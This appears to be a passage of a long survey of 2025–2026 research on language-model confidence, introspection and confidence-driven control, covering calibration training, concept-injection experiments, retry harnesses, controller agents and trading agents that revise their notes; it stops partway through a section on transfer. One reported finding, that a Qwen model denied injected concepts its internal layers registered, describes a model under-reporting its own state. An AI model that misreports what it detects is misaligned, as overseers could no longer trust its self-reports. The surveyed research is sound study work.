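A model favours some answers over others on any question, so it can always use consistency as a clue to whether it is right. The clue is useful when the model is fairly accurate on a subject, because most of the answers it strongly favours are then right. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one option for 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. If its confidence depends only on consistency, it must give all 100 answers the same confidence. The training penalizes squared errors, so the best choice is 80%, which is 20 points too low for the 80 right answers and 80 points too high for the 20 wrong ones.

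A user would most want to know about the 20 confident errors. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect them without outside evidence, because it learned from text that contains falsehoods and can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. The expenses agent that added dollars to euros would probably have done the same on every attempt, so its consistency would have been high. Only outside evidence, such as the currency column or the employee's objection, could have revealed the mistake.

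A model's past accuracy on familiar kinds of questions can reveal some confident errors. For example, a model that has learned from its frequent failures at long multiplication can assign low confidence to its next answer, even if it produces that answer readily. The researchers compare this to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model, and compare reading one's own consistency to first-person knowledge. A system that combined both might do better than one that used either alone. But knowledge of past performance stops helping when the questions become unfamiliar, which is also when people are least able to check the answers.

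People may rely on consistency too. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy, though the experiment defined consistency differently.

All ten models are small. The largest, phi-4, has about 14 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed all of them to run on a single chip. None could reason before answering. Reasoning may reveal a contradiction in an answer a model would otherwise have given with confidence, so these results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could learn from the same training.

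### Whether trained confidence carries over to new tasks

Larger models show a similar limit when the training rewards them for stating confidence in words. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. They had a model answer each training question ten times and counted how many answers agreed with the most common one. They based the target confidence for each question on how often the model was right at that level of agreement. If it was right on 70% of the questions where all ten answers agreed, the target for each of those questions was about 70%.

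This method builds in the blind spot that Yax and colleagues found. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, the question gets the same target, apart from a little random noise, as if the model had given the same right answer ten times. Converting agreement to success rate does correct general overconfidence. Without the conversion, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error was 0.27 higher on average, but its AUROC was about the same.

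After training, GPT-4.1-mini was much better at predicting its own accuracy on new questions from the training subjects. In mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from knowing more answers. AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 within the training subjects and 0.05 on three benchmarks from outside them.

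The researchers also trained the model to express confidence by saying which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well it rated its confidence on single questions after each kind of training, on subjects it had not trained on.

| Test questions | Measure | Before | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
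| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training the model to compare questions did not improve its ratings of them, or vice versa. If both skills had drawn on one internal estimate, training on either should have improved the other. Training on both at once produced the best ratings. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but made Llama's slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

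Every kind of training worsened calibration on questions about common misconceptions. A model may well repeat the same popular falsehood every time it answers such a question, so a rule that bases confidence on agreement among its answers could easily make it overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Differences between subjects, models and rating scales

Models with no special training in confidence also vary across kinds of task. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, a model answered each question and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. Its score was the share of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the share of its correct answers that it withdrew, so a model that withdrew answers at random would score about 0.

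Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 percentage points for self-monitoring on a test of learning rules about invented words and 93 points on a test of comparing quantities. Self-monitoring probably does vary between subjects, but these scores are too unreliable to measure by how much. Sonnet got only two of the 88 questions about quantities wrong. The published figures imply that it withdrew both of those answers and six of its 86 correct ones. Its score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of correct answers withdrawn, or 100% − 7% = 93 points. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, it would have scored 43. Each model also took the test only once.

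Larger models were not always better at withdrawing wrong answers. On a 90-question calibration test, scores rose with size from 17 to 28 points in the GPT-5.4 family, stayed at about 17 or 18 in the Gemma family, and fell from 30 to 11 among three Qwen models. The largest Qwen model specializes in code, so size was not the only difference among the three.

The test of invented words also contained six trick questions. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, chose to keep every answer, and bet that each was right. Confident errors of this kind therefore also occur in models other than the small ones that Yax and colleagues trained.

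Even the choice of numbers on the rating scale can change the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly. When the scale began at 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

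A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results than 0 to 100 for every model. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini's from 0.74 to 0.79. These ratios call for some caution because Dai and Wang calculated both halves of each ratio from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli abandoned the measure for open-ended questions because of this problem. Still, comparing two models may be misleading if they rated their confidence on different scales.

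Using more confidence values does not necessarily make a model's ratings more informative. When Steyvers and colleagues added random noise to their training targets, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values on trivia questions, compared with 12 without the noise, but its calibration and AUROC stayed about the same.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

A trained model's confidence can be useful without showing that the model examines its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which requires the model's report to depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. Low confidence on a question about an obscure disease may not meet this condition, because an outsider who knows that models struggle with obscure diseases could have predicted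 it.

The other condition is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations, such as the fact that it produced an answer by guessing. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representations, but nobody would call that introspecting on them. Singh and colleagues also imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside a network exceed a certain size. It could detect tampering very reliably while only reacting to large numbers, so high accuracy can't establish second-order computation. Researchers need experiments in which second-order computation and a simpler mechanism like this one predict different results, and eventually evidence of how the model produces its reports.

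This standard is stricter than the functional definitions most work on confidence uses. Some philosophers also think people know their own minds largely by inference, as they know other people's. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily meet that looser standard, but they criticize the claim that models can inspect their own internal states.

They re-examined a kind of test in which a model must predict labels that researchers derived from its internal activity. In one version, Llama-3.1-8B read short sentences describing behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. The original researchers had labelled each sentence using a classifier trained on the model's internal representations of such sentences. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences.

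The labels largely reflected whether the behaviour was wrong, so the model could have predicted them by judging the sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the original moral labels before training the classifier, the classifier's output no longer matched anything obvious in the text, and the model's accuracy in predicting it fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the test, the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the model's activity. A simple classifier that saw only the words, before the model had processed them, predicted those labels at least as well as the model did.

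The same problem appeared in a test about conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given a text that names Rome instead. The model then had to predict which of three categories described how strongly each belief registered inside it. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of its original belief correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the two names, without the misleading text, was correct 55% of the time. One possible reason is that misleading text has less effect on a model's beliefs about names it has seen often.

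These results show that a model could pass the tests without privileged access, but they don't rule out that it has some. For instance, the shuffled labels may have corresponded to an arbitrary feature of the model's activity that even a system able to introspect would struggle to report.

The same question applies to the trained confidence in the study by Yax and colleagues. They describe consistency as first-person knowledge, but did not test whether another model could learn to predict it from the questions alone. Binder and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a different ability, training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's. The model predicting itself did better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models may have differed in other ways. Its experiments accounted for how similar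 the models were, and a model's judgements about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

### Games that reveal confidence without asking for it

A model can learn from human writing to talk convincingly about its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts methods from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail. Ackerman first tested which questions a model could answer. In the Delegate Game, the model then sees how a teammate did on earlier questions and chooses whether to answer each new question or leave it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's score.

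A model could do fairly well in this game by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman statistically controlled for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty, including in some cases the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Even then, many of the 17 models were more likely to answer the questions they could get right, but the correlation was never above about 0.3.

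The models' decisions were more closely related to how evenly they had spread their probability over the options in the earlier test (with correlations of up to nearly 0.5) than to whether they were right. This spread is the entropy H in the formula for consistency, so even without training, models seem to act on something like their own consistency.

But they used the signal poorly. Visible signs of difficulty often influenced their decisions to delegate at least as much as the signal did, and some models delegated questions that asked for a number even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5 points on one set of questions and 9 on another. GPT-5, running without its reasoning mode, delegated so rarely that its choices revealed little about its confidence.

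In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The model is told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To comply, it has to predict what it would say and avoid saying it. For comparison, Ackerman used a neutral prompt in which models were told that their earlier answer had been lost and asked to choose again. After adjusting for changes under the neutral prompt, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

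On both sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 showed no sign of changing their answers by choosing at random, picking something implausible, or adding noise to their decisions. They tended to switch to the option they had previously ranked second, and their probabilities were no more spread out.

The games are good evidence that models can use information about their own likely answers to control what they do. What an outsider could tell from the question explains only part of this behavior. The games are weaker evidence of second-order computation. In the Second Chance Game, a model might suppress its strongest answer without representing it as the answer it would have given. In the Delegate Game, possible answers might compete directly with the option to delegate. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they had to choose only between the words for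 answering and delegating, which makes direct competition less likely but does not rule it out.

### Injected concepts

The most direct attempt to test introspection is to change a model's internal activity and see whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activity when it was asked about other words. Lindsey then wrote a prompt telling the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one, and added the pattern to the model's activity while it read the prompt.

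A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported the injection before writing the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own output. With the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes cannot explain the result.

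In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word was an accident, but it was more likely to call the word intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. The model apparently checked the word against its activity from before the word appeared, which is closer to something an agent might need when reviewing its own work.

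These experiments meet the condition of privileged access because the injection appears nowhere in the text. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show second-order computation and that failures were more common than successes.

Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detects anything unusual would pass. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. They could not test the Claude models from the outside, so they used open-weight models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, as Claude had, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection,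 while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

This is strong evidence that a good score on the original test does not show that a model can recognize changes to its own activity, but it does not settle what Opus 4.1 did. Lindsey required the model to name the concept as well as notice something odd. In a separate experiment, Claude models could report an injected concept while correctly copying out the sentence they were reading. But neither experiment asked the models to tell an injection from a misleading prompt.

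Other experiments suggest that models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied earlier injections although its middle layers contained clear signs of them. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reported that light training produced a detection rate of up to 95.5% on new concepts, with no false alarms. But training may give a model a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general ability, much as calibration training taught models about familiar questions.

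Detecting an injected concept is also very different from detecting a mistake, because an injection disturbs the model's normal activity, while a confident error may produce no unusual activity to detect.

In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. Only developers can test the most promising candidates for introspection in this way, so Shiller argues that researchers at those companies need to show that their models are different. Running the misleading-prompt trials on Claude would be an obvious start.

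## Using a model's confidence to decide when to try again

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin et al., 2026) tested whether models reason longer on problems they rate themselves less likely to solve. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated their chance of success before and after solving each of 100 problems. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings. The researchers measured effort by dividing the length of a model's reasoning on each problem by that model's average. The Anthropic models often wrote less when confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Across the nine models, low confidence did not reliably lead to more reasoning.

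This measure can show that the models don't share a simple habit of writing more when they are unsure about a problem, but it can't show that they control their effort badly. Only the first rating could have influenced the length of the reasoning, because a model gives the second after the reasoning has ended. A long struggle may also have lowered the second rating. More reasoning isn't always the best response to doubt either, because a model with no chance of solving a problem should stop early.

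Response length is a poor measure of effort. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 responses per question from eight variants of open-weight reasoning models and found that longer responses were usually less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59. An internal measure, the share of words for which the model's prediction keeps changing until its late layers, worked better, with an average correlation with accuracy of 0.69. Responses can also get longer on harder problems without keeping accuracy from falling. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% on trivial puzzles to 6% on the hardest, while the average length of the tested models' responses increased several-fold.

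### When models act on their own confidence

Experiments that let a model decline to answer give better evidence on whether it uses confidence to control its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did. The researchers then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated confident answers from hesitant ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activity towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they shifted it towards high confidence. However, they had defined confident answers partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so the direction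 may also have captured its willingness to abstain.

Models seem much worse at adjusting to the cost of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c that answers can expect to score

c − (1 − c)λ,

so it should answer only if c is at least λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, that means 91% confidence. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, went on answering almost every question on Humanity's Last Exam as the penalty rose to 100. Telling them to use their confidence changed very little.

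When the researchers applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, every model lost fewer points under the high penalties. But each model's average score was still below zero, the score it would get by never answering. This outside rule therefore fixed the models' failure to respond to risk, but not their overconfidence.

These results are compatible if models tend to hold back when unsure but do not adjust that tendency to the stakes. The prompt also affects how often models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues urged their models to be very careful, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of factual questions fell from 72% to 35% without such a warning. In that study, stated confidence tracked whether a model would commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer was right.

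### A problem's path through the retry loop

Cao and colleagues have the model rate its own confidence and a harness decide whether to try again. In one of their test problems, the model is given a diagram of twenty resistors, each with resistance R, and has to find the resistance between two points.

Sonnet 4.6 first estimates its chance of success without calculating anything, and in this example it gave 0.45. A second call then produces a solution, an answer, a new rating and a short reason for the rating. Sonnet misread the diagram as a four-by-two grid, answered 4R and rated its answer 0.72.

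A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to stop. The researchers fitted it to Sonnet's ratings and results on the 100 problems, which were separate from the test benchmarks. The classifier, a support vector machine, draws a boundary between the combinations of ratings that went with right answers and those that went with wrong ones. A rating of 0.9 may mean different things from different models, so each model needs its own boundary. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) instead trains the model to give calibrated confidence before using that confidence to decide when to stop.

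The classifier's output triggered another attempt at the resistor problem. The harness gave Sonnet its earlier answer, the rating and the reason, along with an instruction to try a different method. It left out the earlier reasoning so that Sonnet would be less likely to repeat the mistake. Sonnet reexamined the diagram, recognized a three-by-two lattice and answered 2R with much higher confidence. The loop, which allows up to four attempts, then stopped.

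If there is more than one attempt, a separate model call chooses among them. The call receives every answer with its reasoning, in random order, but none of the ratings, and it can't write a new answer. For the resistors, the harness returned 2R, the correct answer.

The ratings vary little between attempts at the same problem, so hiding them from the selector loses little information. Their standard deviation was typically 0.05 within a problem, compared with 0.27 across problems. Like many monitors of long tasks, they are therefore better for identifying hard problems than for identifying bad attempts. On a question about a Ming general's first major defeat in Vietnam, Sonnet named a different province in each of four attempts. The second was right, but the classifier did not stop there, so the selector had to find it by comparing the reasoning.

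### How much the confidence added

The main test used 1,859 questions covering expert-level science, programming and image-based problems. The aggregator in the table is a model that reads four independent attempts and gives a final answer. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own solution.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
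| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Aggregator | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than the aggregator and cost little more than half as much. Self-Refine cost about 4 cents for each percentage point of accuracy gained over the single pass, compared with 6 cents for the harness.

Most of the improvement was on problems where Sonnet first rated its confidence in its answer as low. Accuracy on those rose from 16% to 42%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence problems and from 95.4% to 94.7% on easy coding problems. A retry rule based on confidence is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model is sure about. Sonnet was wrong on a third of the high-confidence problems, and the harness did not reduce that share.

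To separate the value of confidence from that of extra attempts, the researchers ran variants of the harness on 100 of the test questions.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 44.0% |
| Full harness | 47.0% |
| Random retries, same average number of attempts | 45.7% |
| Classifier uses only the rating after each attempt | 45.0% |
| Classifier uses only the estimate before solving | 42.0% |
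| Next attempt also sees the earlier reasoning | 40.0% |

Retrying at random produced more than half of the harness's three-point gain. The remaining difference is about one question in a hundred, and the 95% interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so this test can't show that confidence improved accuracy. The test gives better evidence that confidence helped the harness decide when to stop. When the full harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when stopping was random.

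The main test result is similarly ambiguous. The harness averaged 1.4 attempts per science question, so it retried at most 40% of the questions, yet accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. Either the retries corrected an unusually large share of wrong answers, or the first attempts were already better than an ordinary single pass, perhaps because the harness uses different prompts.

Cao and colleagues ran the full harness only with Sonnet 4.6, the one model of the nine whose ratings met all their standards for discrimination and calibration. The open-weight model GPT-OSS ranked its answers better than Sonnet did (AUROC of 0.87 against 0.75), and the classifier corrected most of its poor calibration, so it might also have benefited from the harness.

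### Giving control to a separate process

On a long task, an agent has to decide more than whether to retry. If it has a promising proof with one doubtful step, it could check that step, look for a way around it or start again. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a controller chooses among these options and workers carry out the task. The controller and workers are separate calls to the same model.

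In each cycle, the controller assesses what the latest results have established, proposes several next actions, evaluates them against the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to one or more workers. In the proof example, it might send a worker only the doubtful step and the argument around it. All results stay in a store that the controller can search, and it carries a short summary from one cycle to the next.

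For comparison, the researchers built a direct-control agent with the same models, workers and maximum number of calls. It chooses each action in a single call, with the whole history in its context. The separate controller did better in all 12 comparisons, across four benchmarks and three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8). The average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of tests with the controller, 63.7% with direct control and 58.0% in OpenAI's Codex.

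Some of this advantage came from making more calls. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, all the agents could make 1,200 calls, but the direct-control agent stopped after using about 18% of them, while the agents with a controller used roughly 90% or more. The extra calls don't explain the whole advantage, though. With Opus 4.8, the direct-control agent doubled its calls as the budget grew but improved by less than three points.

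In some settings, the controller also judged the work more accurately than the workers did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs, the workers' confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. For GPT-5.5 on a set of long reasoning problems, the controller and the workers differed very little.

The extra deliberation can lower scores. When limited to 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. The controller also did worse on chess problems, where a preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking sometimes led the model to reconsider answers that were already right. Dahal and colleagues did not test the stages, the summary and the store separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. They also did not train the controller. They carried the system over to different models and tasks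 through written instructions, which they adapted to each benchmark.

### Training the choice of what to investigate

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to exercise a similar kind of control. In the system, MIRA, a model reads selected evidence from a project's records and either stops or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and a test of success. A fresh agent carries out the order and adds its results to the records. The trained version, MIRA-AC, learns only to write these decisions and to forecast how much further the project will improve. The procedure that selects the evidence, the agent that does the work and its tools stay fixed.

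The forecast is needed because an investigation may help only later. Suppose the best score so far is 0.40. The next investigation rules out a hypothesis but doesn't improve the score, and the one after it raises the best score to 0.70, where it stays. The decision to run the first of these investigations still has a return of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. If the model had forecast a return of 0.10, training would generally make that decision more likely in similar circumstances. Hathidara's agent also learned from the outcomes of episodes, but it forecast success or failure instead of how much the score would still improve.

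The training used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and quick, imperfect measures of quality. A separate evaluation scored the finished work. The table shows how many of 100 tasks the system solved in two research environments, symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data) and BNLearn (finding a network of causes).

| Training of the decision policy | Symbolic regression | BNLearn |
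|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 76 |
| In the same environment | 60 | 48 |
| In three environments, not including BNLearn | 63 | 84 |

Two other tests also trained the system on the environment in which it was tested. In the physics environment, training raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 10, which could easily be chance. In the environment for designing neural networks, the trained system beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 paired runs.

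The 84 on BNLearn is the best evidence in this section that a control policy can transfer. But BNLearn was new only to the part of the training that rewarded decisions. Before that part, the model had learned to forecast progress in all four environments, including BNLearn. The agent doing the work was also the same throughout.

The fall to 48 shows that learning from results can make control worse. A mismatch between the quick measure and the final evaluation may be part of the reason, but it probably isn't all of it, since the system solved only 56 tasks when the researchers trained it on final success instead.

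Training also seems to have changed how the system conducted research. In a language model's comparison of matched runs, the share in which the system kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%, and tests designed to distinguish between competing ideas became more common. The comparison doesn't show that either change caused the better results, and in some of the neural-network tasks, abandoning designs more readily made results worse.

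As with the retry harness, some of the structure's apparent benefit comes from extra computation. Before any training, MIRA with GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems in a set of olympiad-style proofs in each of three trials, while GPT-5.5 alone averaged 67% of the available marks. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers made the simpler systems continue until they had written as much as MIRA. The rest came mainly from four problems, on which the simpler systems mostly repaired their existing arguments while MIRA more often tried different ones.

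### Whose control is it?

Sonnet 4.6 only supplied ratings and reasons, and a separate program, the retry classifier, acted on them. The classifier's control belongs to the agent only if the agent includes the harness as well as the model. Dahal and colleagues lean towards this broader view. They cite Andy Clark and David Chalmers, the philosophers who argued in 1998 that objects outside the head can take part in thinking, and suggest that the controller's stored notes play such a role. People also rely on outside control when they set reminders, and few would say that this makes the remembering not theirs.

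The choice of definition affects what we can conclude about the model, but not how many problems the system solves. Sonnet 4.6 would lose the retry rule if it were moved to another harness. MIRA-AC's policy would move with the weights, though it would still need something to select its evidence and execute its commands. A test of the whole system is therefore good evidence of how that system performs, but only weak evidence of how the same model would perform in another harness.

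In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 mostly older models constructed tasks and measured how often they went ahead and failed in subjects where they were weak. The rate was 60.0% normally and 60.5% when the models saw their own scores in each subject. It fell to 51.4% when they were also told how to use the scores, and to 14.3% when an outside rule made the decision for them. The rule made the system safer but gave the models no more control than before. The 14.3% figure assumes that whoever receives a task always solves it. With a helper who was right half the time, overall success rose only from 37% to 48%.

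Sonnet also cannot change the rule that decides when it tries again. Cao and colleagues' harness uses a classifier fitted on 100 problems, and its boundary stays fixed afterwards. If Sonnet's high ratings are less reliable on new problems, the harness will keep accepting wrong answers until someone refits the classifier. Sonnet could write in its reasons that its ratings have become too high, but the classifier uses only the numerical ratings.

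## Whether agents revise trading rules that stop working

Sonnet 4.6 could not change its rule for when to try again, but many agents can rewrite the notes that guide them. A trading agent might learn to sell when an asset's price is well above its estimated value, because the price soon falls. If the market changes and such prices keep rising, the rule will lose money until the agent revises it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with EvoPathBench, a benchmark of 1,800 task sequences in a simulated market. Using Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, they compared nine methods of carrying experience forward with a baseline that stored nothing. Several methods improved the agents' trading, but none reliably revised a rule that had stopped working.

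### How the sequences work

Each episode is a trading session of 24 time steps. The agent starts with cash and some units of an asset, and can place orders at three of the steps. It sees past prices, public estimates of the asset's value, trading costs, and limits such as the largest order it may place. A simulator calibrated on records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance produces the prices. The agent has to work out which of six kinds of market it is in. In one kind, for example, prices keep moving in the same direction, while in another they drift back towards the asset's value.

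After each episode, the harness clears the context, but the agent can update its stored notes. Each sequence has five episodes and follows one of three patterns, with 600 sequences per pattern.

| Pattern | Episodes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Five from one kind of market | Whether a lesson transfers to new tasks |
| Interference | Two from one kind of market, then three from other kinds | Whether it survives later learning |
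| Reversal | Three that teach a rule, then two that contradict it | Whether the agent revises it |

### Isolating the effect of the notes

The model, its tools and the harness stayed the same throughout a sequence, and only the notes changed. The researchers saved a copy of the notes before the first episode and after each one, giving six checkpoints, K0 to K5. They then tested the agent on held-out episodes with each copy. The agent never learned the results of these tests and could not update its notes from them. If its score on the same held-out episode changed between two checkpoints, the cause must be the notes or chance.

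Two comparisons show what the notes contribute. If Y is the score on a held-out episode, then

gain = average of (Y with the method − Y of the baseline),

effect of notes = average of (Y with notes − Y with notes switched off).

The researchers switch the notes off by removing them from the prompt for the test. A method might beat the baseline by luck, but if its score also drops without the notes, the notes are more likely to be the reason it did better.

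Transfer is the gain at K5 in an accumulation sequence. Lin and colleagues measured it on similar tasks and shifted tasks. Similar tasks had new prices and settings, and shifted tasks also changed how the agent saw the market or which traders it faced.

For retention, they tested the agent on the same held-out episode at K2, before the unrelated learning, and at K5, after it:

retention loss = max(0, Y at K2 − Y at K5).

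They then subtracted the baseline's average loss. Revision uses a held-out episode that follows the new rule. The agent attempts it at K3, before it has seen any contradicting evidence, and again at K4 and K5:

revision = (Y at K5 − Y at K3) − (the same change for the baseline).

The score itself is the agent's return on its starting wealth, minus penalties:

Y = final wealth / starting wealth − 1 − 0.01 × violations − 2 × max(0, drawdown − limit).

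Drawdown is the largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak. Suppose an agent ends 2% richer, breaks one trading limit, and has a drawdown of 22% when the limit is 20%. Its score is 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, equivalent to losing 3% of its starting wealth.

The figures below are almost certainly percentage points of starting wealth, although the published results have no stated unit. If they were fractions, a gain of 1.60 would be 160% of starting wealth, which is implausible with only three trading decisions and strict limits on holdings.

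### From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 5

One reversal sequence took place in a market where recent orders strongly affect prices. The agent used SkillBoost, a method that drafts several versions of the trading instructions and tests them on past episodes before saving one. No draft had passed by K3, so the agent took the first held-out test without instructions.

The fourth episode was the first to contradict the old rule. SkillBoost wrote four new drafts and tested them on this episode and the three earlier ones. One draft changed no scores. The others had these effects:

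| Draft | Earlier episodes | New episode | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hold more or less of the asset depending on how mispriced it looks | −0.68 | +3.38 | +0.34 |
| B: trade towards the estimated value if the expected gain is above 0.05% | −2.94 | +12.14 | +0.83 |
| C: trade whenever the expected gain is positive | +5.29 | −8.92 | +1.74 |

SkillBoost saves a draft only if it improves the average score and makes fewer than 25% of the test episodes worse. With four episodes, one worse result is enough to reject a draft. A and B each did worse on one earlier episode, and C did worse on the new one, so SkillBoost saved nothing. The agent therefore had no instructions at K4, just as at K3, and only chance could have changed its held-out score.

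The limit on worse results protects what an agent has already learned. But after a reversal, the earlier episodes test a rule that no longer applies, so the limit can block the revision the agent needs. If SkillBoost had used only the two latest episodes, it would have saved B.

The fifth episode gives an agent one more chance to update its notes before the last test at K5. Averages over the reversal sequences show how the main methods changed relative to the baseline, which is always 0.

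| Method | K3 | K4 | K5 | Revision from K3 to K5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.63 | −0.16 | 0.09 | +0.72 |
| SkillGrad | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | +0.62 |
| SkillOpt | 0.03 | −0.56 | 0.44 | +0.41 |
| SkillBoost | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.19 | −0.45 | 0.41 | +0.23 |
| SkillX | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.19 | +0.19 |

Single-Evidence Memory, which writes rules from individual episodes, had the highest revision score because it started lowest. At K5, it was still below four of the other methods. An agent that had learned the old rule well would be expected to have a negative score at K3, since the rule now misleads it. But generally bad notes could also produce a negative score, and the revision score doesn't show which is the cause.

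The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for showing that an agent has adapted. It recommends testing the agent before and after a change and checking that it kept the abilities the change did not affect. EvoPathBench also measures retention, but in separate sequences, so a good revision score doesn't show that the agent changed only the rule that had failed.

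### Transfer and retention

The methods differed more clearly in how well their lessons transferred. For retention, a negative figure means a smaller loss than the baseline's.

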